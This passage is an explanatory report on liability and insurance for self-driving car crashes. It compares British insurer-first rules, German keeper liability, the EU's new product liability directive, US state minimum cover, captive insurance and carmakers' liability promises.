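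The bill would not abolish Ben's claim. According to a PolicyRisk summary, complying with the federal rules would not remove liability under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims, and states would keep their authority over insurance. The bill would stop some states from requiring manufacturers to report crash data to them, which could make evidence harder to find. But a plaintiff who obtained the safety case could compare the company's assumptions with what its cars did.

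A clause that preserves injury claims may not protect all of them. Existing federal vehicle safety law has such a clause, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection, and the claim would have undermined that choice. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a claim about a type of seat belt because letting carmakers choose the belt type was not an important aim of the federal rule. A company could use *Geier* if regulators had deliberately left the choice of a particular software design to companies, but its argument would be weaker if it had merely described that design in its own safety case.

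A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. The House transportation committee passed it 62 to 2 in May 2026 (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026), and it then awaited a vote by the full House. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the manufacturer would normally take on a human driver's duties while the system drives. Strict liability claims and existing legal defences would remain.

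That rule is close to what Widen and Koopman want for all automated vehicles. If it became law while cars remained under state rules, someone hit by a driverless truck would know which company was responsible for its driving, but someone hit by a robotaxi might still have to argue in court over who was responsible.

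## Laws that make the insurer or keeper pay first

Britain and Germany each make one party compensate people injured by a self-driving car before anyone works out what went wrong. That party is the car's insurer in Britain and the keeper, the person or company that runs the car, in Germany, where the keeper's insurer pays. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The insurer can then use its right of recourse to claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

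Allianz supports this design. Stefan Sellschopp, an autonomous vehicle expert at its subsidiary Allianz Partners, argues that whoever puts the vehicle on the road should be strictly liable, and that the companies involved should work out who reimburses whom only after insurance has paid. In his view, an injured person should not have to find out whether the operator, the software provider or the carmaker was at fault. Travelers has made a similar case in the United States. Both companies sell motor insurance, so they benefit from a rule that keeps these claims in motor policies. However, if the insurer cannot recover its money, other motorists pay for the faulty software through their premiums.

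### A broken wrist in Manchester

Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light and hits Ben as he crosses a Manchester street, breaking his wrist, and the injury is worth £15,000 in compensation. Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road, so Ben can claim directly from the taxi's insurer. He has to show that the taxi at least partly caused the accident and what the injury has cost him, but he doesn't need to hire an engineer or find out who wrote the software.

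The insurer must also pay for damage to other people's property, up to £1.2 million per accident, but not for damage to the taxi itself. Passengers can claim, and so can the person in charge of a private car that was driving itself. Cover for the person in charge is new, because a driver who causes an ordinary crash gets nothing from their own third-party liability cover.

If Ben stepped into the road while looking at his phone, section 3 reduces his payment for contributory negligence, which is the victim's share of the blame. Courts usually set the reduction by comparing the victim's carelessness with the defendant's, but here the defendant is an insurer that did nothing careless. The Act therefore treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. The court must then apply whatever reduction Ben would face in a claim against some other person, but the Act doesn't identify that person.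 In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, the legal scholar Goudkamp calls these provisions "nothing short of an embarrassment". He suggests the court may have to imagine a human driving as the car did. A human who ran a red light would bear most of the blame, so Ben might lose 20% and receive £12,000.

Under Section 3, the insurer also owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate.

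Section 4 deals with old or altered software. Suppose Anna's self-driving car hit Ben after she ignored a safety-critical update. The insurer must still pay Ben, but it can recover the money from Anna, to the extent her policy allows, if she knew or should have known the update was safety-critical. If Anna was hurt too, the policy can exclude or limit her own claim. Similar rules apply if she altered the software in a way the policy prohibits. An update is safety-critical only if the car would be unsafe to use without it.

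This gives private owners a strong reason to install fixes promptly. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, finds the rule too harsh. An owner whose garage has poor mobile reception is much less to blame than one who deliberately blocks the car's signal, and some owners will have disabilities that make it hard to judge which updates matter. He would rather reduce the owner's payment according to how much the owner is to blame.

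Section 5 gives the insurer its right of recourse. Once the insurer has settled with Ben, anyone else who was liable to him has the same liability to the insurer, which has two years to bring a claim. The insurer cannot profit from this. If Ben accepted £12,000 and the insurer later recovered £14,000 from the developer, it would owe him the other £2,000.

### Who falls outside the British Act

Section 2 has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles on an official list. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that the government had not published a list by February 2026. Nobody can claim under the section until the government lists a vehicle or a new approval system replaces the list.

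London's first robotaxis would not qualify anyway, because under the 2018 Act a car is driving itself only if no individual controls it or needs to monitor it. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey.

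Goudkamp uses a similar case to criticise the Act. If a car that needs monitoring hits a pedestrian because of a software fault, and the driver has no time to react, the driver is not negligent and the insurer is not liable under section 2. The pedestrian has to bring a product liability claim or show that somebody else was careless. The pedestrian could be worse off with a blameless driver in the car than with nobody in it.

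Uninsured cars are another gap. Goudkamp and Morgan both write that the owner is liable if the car is uninsured, but section 2, *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*, makes the owner pay only if the car has no insurance and did not legally need any, because it belongs to an exempt public body or is in the service of the Crown. A police force that ran uninsured driverless cars under the exemption would have to pay Ben itself, while a private owner who illegally let a policy lapse would owe him nothing under section 2. When Goudkamp and Morgan wrote, the Motor Insurers' Bureau also had no agreement covering uninsured self-driving cars.

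The Act treats some other victims unusually well. English courts have excused a driver who lost control because of an illness he could not have known about, so a pedestrian injured in that way may get nothing, while one injured by an equally unforeseeable software fault would receive full compensation. A stranger who develops a mental illness after watching a human driver kill someone usually has no claim, but the Act does not appear to stop a stranger from claiming after watching a self-driving car do the same. Goudkamp objects that which victims are treated better depends on luck.

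Morgan adds that the difference could discourage people from adopting automated cars that are just as safe as human drivers. Suppose that human drivers and software each injure 100 pedestrians over the same distance, and that a court would find the driving negligent in 90 of the cases in each group. The human drivers' insurer pays 90 people and the software's insurer pays 100, or 11% more. This disadvantage is small if self-driving cars cause far fewer injuries, as Waymo's record suggests. Morgan favors considering strict liability for human drivers too.

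### What the 2024 Act adds

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is mainly about safety and responsibility for driving. It keeps the insurer's duty to pay but replaces the list with a system of authorisation. To get a vehicle authorised, a company must show that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Usually the carmaker or software developer becomes the "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A robotaxi service also needs a licensed operator to handle matters such as maintenance and breakdowns. The person in charge of a private car will generally be immune from prosecution for how it drives itself.

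These roles should help an insurer seeking recourse, because it will know which company is responsible for the driving. They do not make that company automatically liable to the insurer. But regulators will be able to fine the company, suspend its authorisation or make it provide redress, so recourse will not be the only financial pressure on developers.

Little of this was in force by late 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that nearly all of Part 5, which covers permits for automated passenger services, took effect on May 15. These permits allow driverless trials, but Popa found in September that no operator had completed even the first stage of the process in London. A ban on advertising driver assistance as "self-driving" starts on January 7, 2027. In February, Simmons & Simmons expected most of the remaining provisions to take effect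 in the second half of 2027.

The government was also still consulting, until September 2026, on the principles it will use to judge safety. The draft requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. British law treats a product as defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. If the final version keeps the draft's standard, an insurer could argue that the public is entitled to expect that level of safety. But a court might not accept a single failure as proof of a defect, since careful drivers also make occasional mistakes.

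### A broken wrist in Hamburg

If the taxi knocks Ben down in Hamburg, he can claim under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which makes the keeper strictly liable for death, injury or property damage arising from the operation of a vehicle. This liability is more than a century old and also covers human driving. ACE (2023), a German motoring club, told a traffic law conference that it still applies when a vehicle uses automated driving functions.

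The keeper is the person or company that runs the car at its own expense and decides how to use it. For a robotaxi, that is normally the operator. Germany legalised Level 4 driving in defined areas in 2021. The bill assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of Level 4 cars for the foreseeable future, so lawmakers expected the old rule to apply to companies.

Ben can use the taxi's number plate to find its insurer and claim directly against that insurer. He must show that his injury arose from the taxi's operation. The insurer then has three months to make an offer or explain why it will not. It can reduce the payment if Ben was careless, but it cannot defend itself by showing that the software met every industry standard.

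The keeper's main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have averted even with the greatest care. A software fault does not qualify, because it comes from the vehicle. Whether a hack qualifies is less clear, because the attacker is outside the vehicle but exploits a weakness in it. The keeper is also generally not liable if someone used the car without permission and the keeper did nothing to make that possible.

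German law limits what the keeper owes without proof of fault. For automated driving it doubles the limits, from €5 million to €10 million for all deaths and injuries from one event, and from €1 million to €2 million for property damage. To recover more, a victim has to prove negligence or bring a product liability claim. The limits apply to each event, so 40 separate crashes from one faulty release would normally have 40 separate limits. This means they protect a keeper much better from one catastrophic crash than from many ordinary ones.

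At Level 3, a person who switches the system on still counts as the driver, as ACE explains. That person is liable too unless they can show that they were not at fault. The car must record when control passes between the human and the system, and the keeper must make the record available to people who need it for a claim. A Level 4 car has no driver, but a human "technical supervisor" must be able to shut it down remotely, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover that person.

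| | Great Britain, under the 2018 Act | Germany, under keeper liability |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable to Ben | The insurer | The keeper, with a direct claim against the insurer |
| If a human must monitor the software | Ordinary negligence rules apply | Strict liability still applies |
| If a human is driving | Ordinary negligence rules apply | Strict liability still applies |
| Limit for injuries | None in the Act | €10 million per event for automated driving |
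| Limit for property damage | £1.2 million per accident | €2 million per event for automated driving |
| Injured person behind the wheel | Can claim if the car was driving itself | Usually cannot claim |

Germany's rule avoids most of Goudkamp's objections. Under it, a pedestrian's rights do not depend on whether a person or a computer was driving, and the insurer gains little by arguing about who was in control. Britain would have to change the law for millions of ordinary drivers to get the same result.

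### The new European rules on defective software

Ben could also sue the taxi's maker in Germany, but he has little reason to once an insurer has paid him. The European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), will therefore matter most to insurers trying to recover what they have paid. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and lets an insurer that has paid an injured person take over that person's claim. It leaves other grounds for claims under national law in place, so Ben can still claim against the keeper.

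The Directive treats software as a product in its own right, whether it is supplied in a car or over the internet. A developer can therefore be strictly liable for a defective driving system even if another company built the car. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's cybersecurity and any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

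The most important change for driverless fleets is how the rules treat software updates. Under the old rules, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. Waymo's school bus fault arrived in a later release, so a maker might have been able to use that defence for the same fault in a European car. The new rules remove the defence when the defect comes from software or an update under the maker's control, or when the maker failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

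A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented facts that make the claim plausible. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can require the maker to present the material in an understandable form, which is useful if the evidence is millions of lines of driving logs. This is a large change for countries where one side in a lawsuit can seldom demand the other's documents. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but several presumptions make this easier:

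| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes unless the maker disproves it |
|---|---|
| The maker did not disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
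| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Running a red light in clear weather looks like an obvious malfunction, so Ben's insurer might never have to explain which part of the software failed. If the car instead misjudged a faint shape in fog, the insurer would probably have to argue that the system was too complex for it to prove the defect, and the maker could reply with its own tests.

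Makers still have a defence if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. They can also use the development risk defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. It is not enough that the maker's own tests missed it. A developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have thought to test a car near a flooded road. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany is keeping this defence in most cases, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

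Germany is also removing a cap that would have limited how much insurers could recover from a maker after a shared fault. Its old product liability law limited a maker's total liability for injuries from the same defect to €85 million. If one software release injured 1,000 people at an average cost of €100,000, insurers relying on that law could have recovered at most €85 million of the €100 million. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, notes in *Product liability extended* that the new rules have no such cap, and it expects more people to sue.

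The rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave December 9, but Reed Smith explains that the EU has corrected it. A car sold in November 2026 normally stays under the old rules, and the average car on European roads is about 12 years old, so both sets of rules will apply for years. An update that substantially changes the car's safety may count as a new product. An insurer could also argue that a new software release is itself a product, even on an old car.

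### Many countries are late

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. When Reed Smith checked in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no progress that the firm could find.

Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that it takes effect on December 9. Austria and Bulgaria were much further behind. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows that Austria finished consulting on a draft in mid-November but had not sent a bill to parliament. Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by November 27, although the new rules would apply retroactively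 if parliament passed them late.

A missed deadline matters because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. Until a late country passes its own law, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the Directive as far as possible, but they may not be able to treat an update as a product. An insurer that pays for the same software fault in Germany and Austria could therefore have a better chance of recovering the money from the developer in one country than in the other.

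The rules will also differ within the United Kingdom. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that Northern Ireland must implement the Directive although it is outside the EU. Great Britain does not have to, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity. Northern Ireland is therefore due to get the new European rules on software, but the 2018 Act's insurer liability applies only in Great Britain.

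### Does recourse work?

Bergmann's (2026) lecture slides on liability for autonomous driving list three aims of liability: to compensate victims, to place costs on whoever controls or benefits from the risk, and to prevent harm. A quick payment to Ben achieves only the first. The other two depend largely on whether the insurer can get its money back from the developer.

Recovering £15,000 from a large technology company is rarely worthwhile. If experts and lawyers cost a hypothetical £150,000 and the insurer has an even chance of winning, it expects to recover £7,500 and lose money on the case. But a shared fault produces many similar claims, and an insurer may be able to use much of the same evidence for all of them:

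claims needed to break even = cost of proving the fault ÷ (chance of winning × average claim)

With these numbers, the insurer needs 20 claims. An insurer that covers a whole fleet would have them after 20 crashes, but one that insures a tenth of the private cars of a particular model would have to wait, on average, until the fault had caused 200. In England the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs, which makes a weak case even riskier.

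This is the strongest support for Morgan's argument that the 2018 Act turns insurers into indirect regulators. Insurers can charge more for unsafe models, as supporters of insurance have long proposed, but Morgan thinks their lawsuits matter more. Unlike Ben, who has a single claim for a broken wrist, an insurer sees many crashes involving the same model, can afford experts and can choose a good test case. It can even bring a case that loses money if a win would strengthen its position in later ones.

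Morgan also explains why insurers may not claim against carmakers. Some insurers will have commercial partnerships with carmakers and will not want to sue them. Carmakers also control much of the evidence, and the 2018 Act does not require them to record or share it. He thinks this problem may be smaller than it looks, because insurers can refuse to cover cars whose makers will not cooperate. Insurers could credibly threaten a small carmaker this way, but they may be reluctant to turn away every owner of a popular car.

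The most serious obstacle is that section 5 creates no new claim against a developer, so the insurer can recover only if the developer was already liable to Ben. In a negligence claim, the insurer must identify a careless decision by someone in a chain of companies that may include the carmaker, the software developer and data suppliers. Under British product liability law, it must prove that the product was defective, and the maker can defend itself by showing that the defect was not there when it supplied the product. It is also doubtful whether that law covers software sent over the air. Morgan concludes that when the software itself causes a crash, the insurer will probably bear the loss.

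Goudkamp expects insurers to pursue other drivers more often than software companies. Suppose Anna cuts in front of a driverless taxi, which swerves too far and hits Ben. The taxi's insurer must pay Ben because the taxi partly caused the accident. The insurer can then claim from Anna. If she was negligent, her British insurer will pay, and nobody needs to examine the taxi's source code. Such claims should work well, but they give the taxi's developer no incentive to write better software.

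Recourse should be easier in the EU. If the new disclosure rules halved the cost of proving a fault to £75,000, and the presumptions raised the chance of winning to 75%, the insurer would need seven claims instead of 20. British insurers may still benefit indirectly, because a developer that has to disclose a fault in a German case will find it harder to deny the same fault in London.

All of this is still a prediction. Nobody has tested section 5 against a developer, because no vehicle has been listed as one whose accidents insurers must pay for. European courts will need years to settle what the new presumptions mean.

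If insurers cannot recover their payouts from the maker, motorists in general pay. Goudkamp points out that British policyholders would then bear the cost of overseas companies' mistakes. The maker would also have less reason to prevent crashes. Suppose a software improvement would cost £2 million and prevent £5 million of injury claims. If insurers could recover 90% of what they pay, the improvement would save the maker £4.5 million, more than it cost. If they could recover only 20%, it would save the maker £1 million, and the maker would lose money by making it. Higher premiums for that model might still persuade the maker, but only if buyers noticed them.

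This problem is smaller for a robotaxi company that develops its own software and runs its own cars. Its insurer normally cannot sue it to recover a claim that its policy covers. But the insurer can raise the premium, and the company also pays its retention, so the developer bears much of the cost without a lawsuit. Recourse matters most when the developer sells to others, as with private cars or software licensed to a separate taxi operator.

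### Should makers or the state be part of the scheme?

The British government considered making injured people claim on their own insurance, whatever kind of car was involved, but decided this would be too disruptive and costly. Goudkamp thinks Parliament gave too little thought to this and other options, such as requiring makers to arrange insurance before entering the British market, setting up a public compensation fund, or raising the money from a tax on vehicle sales. A sales tax would reach foreign makers, but a flat tax would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one.

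In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose that once highly automated vehicles are common, their makers should pay directly for all bodily injuries that arise from operating them. A fund financed by the makers would compensate victims whether or not the car had a defect, and victims would give up the right to sue the makers in court. Abraham and Rabin reason that the maker controls nearly everything that affects the safety of such a car, so charging it directly would achieve most of what expensive arguments about defects could, at lower cost.

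For Ben, this scheme would work much like the British one, except that makers would fund it. An insurer could bill the developer without proving anything, so a faulty release that injured 40 people would immediately become expensive for the industry. The cost to the company at fault would depend on how the fund set its charges. If charges were based on each maker's own record, makers would have a strong incentive to prevent faults, but if every maker paid the same amount per car, careful makers would subsidise careless ones.

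The main objection is that makers would also pay for injuries they could not reasonably have prevented. Waymo's cars were not the main contributor in most of their police-reportable crashes. Charging the maker for all injuries in such crashes would raise the price of cars that make the roads safer, which could slow their adoption. Abraham and Rabin's approach makes more sense when few human drivers remain, so they would not introduce it at once. Even then, a maker might charge every buyer the same for this liability, although a car that drives 50,000 miles a year will injure more people than one that drives 5,000.

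Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposes a form of strict liability in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The party responsible for each automated vehicle in a crash would pay the full loss to the state instead of to the victim.

Suppose that two self-driving cars from different companies collide, causing £40,000 of harm to the people in car A and £60,000 to those in car B. Under ordinary strict liability, each side compensates the other:

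| | A's side pays | B's side pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for the other's harm | £60,000 | £40,000 |
| Each pays the full loss to the state | £100,000 | £100,000 |

If company A could have prevented the crash by spending £80,000, society would have been £20,000 better off. Ordinary strict liability gives A no reason to spend it, since the crash costs A only £60,000. Under Shavell's rule, A would save £100,000 by preventing the crash, so it would take the precaution. The rule also doesn't require either side to prove a defect or a court to divide the blame.

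The advantage disappears if one company owns both cars and already pays for everyone's injuries, because it already bears the full £100,000. It also disappears when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, since ordinary strict liability already makes the taxi's side pay for the whole injury. Shavell's scheme would improve incentives most on roads shared by many competing fleets.

Its main weakness is that the injured person does not receive the payment. Shavell expects victims to rely on their own insurance. Britain's health service would treat Ben's wrist, but if he had no insurance against lost earnings, he could go without wages while the state collected £15,000 for his injury. The government could use the revenue to compensate him, but then it would need an office to assess his claim, a job that motor insurers already do.

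## Minimum cover, self-insurance and where the loss finally falls

Ben can collect for his broken wrist only if the company that owes him the money can pay. Many American states therefore make operators prove, before their driverless cars go on the road, that they could pay for at least some of the harm the cars cause. The required amounts vary greatly, and some would cover one terrible crash but very little of the harm from a fault that causes 40 such crashes.

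### What California requires

A company needs a deployment permit from California's DMV to carry paying passengers in the state without a driver. The DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in 2026, requires the company to submit a safety case and to have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads in the conditions where it plans to operate. A maker of heavy trucks needs a million test miles. The rules may not last, because the Teamsters union has vowed to challenge them in court, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

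The company must also show that it can pay $5 million to people its cars injure. The California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), a bill to amend the state's vehicle code, kept that figure for both testing and commercial service. A company can meet the requirement with insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance.

Under a surety bond, another firm (the surety) promises to pay if the company does not. The California Code of Regulations' *Surety Bond* makes the surety liable once the company has failed to pay a final court judgment. The surety can then normally demand the money back from the company, so a bond protects Ben without sparing the company the loss.

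The California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance* requires a company that insures itself to have a net worth of at least $5 million, shown in audited accounts for the previous three years, and no unpaid judgments from motor collisions. Net worth is what a company owns minus what it owes, and it need not be cash. A start-up could qualify with $5 million of sensors and test cars that would sell for far less in a hurry.

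The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to be able to pay "a judgment or judgments" of $5 million in total, not $5 million for each crash or car. If one fault injured 40 people, they might all have to claim on the same $5 million, which is $125,000 each if split equally. The requirement is the same for ten cars as for 4,000, although a bigger fleet can injure more people before anyone stops it.

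In California, cover for testing does not count towards the $5 million required for commercial service. Each car's owner must also meet the state's ordinary minimum, which is $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 for everyone injured in an accident and $15,000 for property damage.

### Other states, and what their minimums would pay

State minimums start much lower than the range PYMNTS gives, which runs from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Smith (2026), in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a survey for Connecticut's legislature, found that 38 states address cover for automated vehicles and that 19 of them require only what they require of any car. In Arizona, where Waymo runs one of its largest services, the minimum is $25,000 for one injured person, $50,000 for everyone injured in a crash and $15,000 for property damage.

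The Arkansas Code requires an automated vehicle programme to meet the federal insurance minimum for trucking companies, which is $750,000 per accident for ordinary freight and up to $5 million for dangerous cargo. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* sets a minimum of $1 million for a driverless car while it is carrying a passenger or logged on to a ride-hailing network. New York requires $5 million per vehicle but allows only testing, with a licensed driver aboard, according to IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026).

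The table applies these minimums to a fault that causes 40 crashes, each involving a different car and costing $1.5 million. The total harm is $60 million.

| State minimum | What it applies to | Most it guarantees for 40 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, ordinary car minimum | Each accident | $2.6 million |
| California, $5 million | The whole company | $5 million, plus up to $3 million from ordinary cover on the cars |
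| Georgia, same as limousines | Each accident | $14 million |
| Arkansas, $750,000 | Each accident | $30 million |
| Florida, $1 million | Each car in service | $40 million |
| New York, $5 million (testing only) | Each vehicle | $60 million |

California's requirement looks among the strictest, and it would be one of the best for a single pedestrian with a $4 million brain injury. It guarantees less than Georgia's when a shared software fault injures many people, because the victims have to divide the same cover. The table shows only the cover that the law guarantees, and companies may carry far more.

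Some of the rules are hard to explain by risk. Smith reports that Kentucky requires $1 million of cover for a private driverless car but no more than $350,000 per accident for a small one run by a commercial carrier, even though the commercial car will probably drive many more miles. According to the Texas DMV, Texas brought in new rules for automated vehicles on February 27, 2026, but in July IIHS still listed the ordinary car minimum there. The Smith and IIHS surveys disagree about a few states. Smith gives Colorado the same minimum as Arizona, while IIHS found that Colorado's law did not address the point.

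Buchanan and Myers report that the insurer Travelers wants compulsory limits to rise because automated vehicles contain more expensive technology. Growing fleets are a stronger reason to raise them. A minimum of $15,000 per car would require $60 million from a fleet of 4,000, enough for the 40 crashes, but only $150,000 from a fleet of ten, too little for one serious injury. A sensible rule would therefore set one minimum for each crash and another that grows with the fleet.

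### How a large operator arranges its cover

A large company usually pays small losses itself, because an insurer would charge it the predictable cost of those claims plus expenses and profit. Above a set amount, called the retention, it buys cover in layers, often from several insurers, since few will risk $60 million on one customer. An insurer in an upper layer pays only when a loss has used up the layers beneath it.

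Suppose a faulty release causes 50 crashes costing $2 million each, and the policies treat them all as one occurrence. The $100 million loss might divide like this:

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $5 million (the retention) | The operator's captive insurer | $5 million |
| Next $20 million | The main liability insurer | $20 million |
| Next $40 million | Other insurers, which recover half from reinsurers | $40 million |
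| Everything above $65 million | The operator | $35 million |

A captive insurer is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The operator pays it premiums, which build up a reserve for paying claims. A captive can also buy reinsurance directly, which an ordinary company usually cannot. But if it covers only its owner, it does not pool the owner's risk with that of other firms. One faulty software release could use up the reserve in a week, and the operator's shareholders would still bear the loss.

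A captive may also lack a licence where its owner's cars drive. For test vehicles, California accepts a policy only from an insurer admitted to do business in the state. The usual solution is fronting, in which a licensed insurer issues the policy and the captive reinsures most of it. If the captive fails, the licensed insurer still owes Ben his money, so it normally demands collateral. Fronting therefore protects victims better than a captive alone, even when nearly all the money comes from the operator.

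### What Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have disclosed

Waymo has not published details of the layers, retention or insurers behind its American fleet. In late 2017 it arranged cover for its first passengers in Phoenix through the start-up Trov, with an affiliate of Munich Re taking the risk. Insurance Business' *Trov and Waymo hook up on ridehailing insurance program* reported that this cover would pay for passengers' lost property, interrupted trips and medical expenses. It would not have covered an injured pedestrian.

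On September 16, 2026, Waymo and Allianz Partners announced that they would work together, starting in Germany. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes work on motor fleet insurance, general and product liability cover, and new kinds of policy for automated fleets. Allianz will also handle claims digitally. Its technology centre will work with Waymo to study crashes, and the two may publish joint research once there are operating data. The companies will also look at ways to recover stranded cars, like those in San Francisco's power cut.

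PYMNTS reports that Allianz will cover Waymo's launches in London and Munich, while Browning mentions only Germany as the starting point, with other European markets possible later. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets*, treats the deal as further evidence that liability was never the great obstacle Europeans often suppose it to be. The announcement shows that a major insurer is willing to do business with a driverless fleet, but its willingness to insure ordinary crashes is little evidence that it would cover a fleet-wide fault.

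The companies have not announced how much the policies will pay, what share of each loss Waymo will keep, what the premium depends on or how much of the risk Allianz will pass to reinsurers. They also have not explained how many occurrences a shared fault would count as. These details matter more than usual because Allianz might provide both the motor policy and the product liability policy. Under the pay-first approach in Allianz's *Liability and Safety*, Allianz would first pay Ben under the motor policy. If it then tried to recover the money under Waymo's product liability policy, it would be claiming from itself. Ben would avoid a dispute between insurers, but one company would carry more of the risk.

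Tesla has told investors in its annual reports that it generally self-insures against vehicle product liability claims and would probably pay them from company funds. It has not disclosed the insurance cover for its robotaxis. Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, designs its own cars and software and runs its own service, so it has fewer partners to share a loss with. It has not disclosed its insurers or the limits of its cover. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a $100 million loss either company would pay itself.

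### Contracts that move the loss

Several companies may work on one robotaxi trip. In October 2025 Insurance Journal reported that a firm called Moove ran Waymo's fleet operations and charging in Phoenix, and that Uber offered Waymo's cars on its app in Atlanta and Austin. If a Waymo car in one of these cities injures someone, the victim's lawyer may sue several of these companies, especially if a dirty sensor might have contributed to the crash.

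The companies use indemnity clauses, in which one promises to cover certain losses of another, to decide in advance who will pay. A fleet manager might cover crashes caused by poor maintenance, while the developer covers those caused by software. These promises bind only the companies that make them, so Ben can still claim against any company that is legally liable to him.

Suppose a radar supplier's faulty part causes $60 million of injuries. The operator pays the victims. The developer has promised to cover the operator's whole loss, but the supplier has promised the developer no more than $10 million.

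| Stage | Operator bears | Developer bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator pays the victims | $60 million | $0 | $0 |
| The developer covers the operator | $0 | $60 million | $0 |
| The supplier pays the developer up to its limit | $0 | $50 million | $10 million |
| The same, if the developer can find only $30 million of its own | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million |

The supplier made the mistake but pays a sixth of the cost. This may still be reasonable, because a firm that sells a $200 radar could not accept unlimited liability for every car that uses it, and the developer can test the part and design software that copes when it fails. But the contract reduces the supplier's incentive to spend money on quality, and it protects the operator only to the extent that the developer can pay.

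HUB International warns that software developers often accept such promises without checking that their own policies cover them. Many liability policies exclude, with some exceptions, liability that the policyholder takes on only by contract. A developer could believe it has $50 million of cover, then find that its insurer will pay none of what it owes the operator. HUB has an interest in raising this problem because it sells advice on it, but a small developer eager to sign its first large carmaker would find it hard to refuse the clause.

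Bargaining power probably explains much of how companies divide losses in their contracts. A ride-hailing platform that controls access to passengers can demand protection against losses from a small developer, while a developer with the only working software can demand it from the platform. Companies seldom publish these contracts, so regulators and victims may learn who is supposed to pay only after a crash.

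### What carmakers have promised

In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. But Erik Coelingh, a Volvo engineer, told the BBC that the company would pay if a flaw in its technology caused the crash, but not if the owner had misused the system or another driver was to blame. A maker would often have been liable for a design flaw anyway, so the promise mainly offered to spare people a long dispute over liability.

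Volvo announced an unsupervised motorway system called Ride Pilot in 2022 but had not put it on sale by the end of 2025, so no private owner had yet been able to rely on the promise.

Mercedes-Benz got further and began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. The company accepted responsibility for the system's own failures, but not for every crash that happened while it was on, as press reports often implied. A driver who ignored a request to take over could still be liable, and in Germany the keeper's insurer would still pay the victim first. The system worked only on certain motorways, and in Germany at first only at up to 60 kilometres an hour, conditions in which crashes should be fairly rare and mild. In January 2026 Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, the model that introduced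 it, because of low demand and high costs. The commitment may still matter to people who already own a car with the system, but it no longer applies to buyers of the new S-Class.

In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for losses in China when its cars crash while parking themselves. Owners can go to BYD's service department instead of their insurer, so a claim should not raise their premium. BYD can afford this because parking crashes are cheap. If one in every thousand cars had such a crash each year, at $500 each, the annual bill for a million cars would be $500,000. If BYD made the same promise for motorway driving, one faulty software update could cost it billions.

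Tesla, by contrast, leaves insurance for the Cybercab to the owner, who cannot steer it. A buyer comparing makers' promises to take "responsibility" needs to check whether each promise is in the sale contract, whether it covers injuries as well as repairs, and what happens if the maker and the owner disagree about the cause of a crash.

### When a company cannot pay

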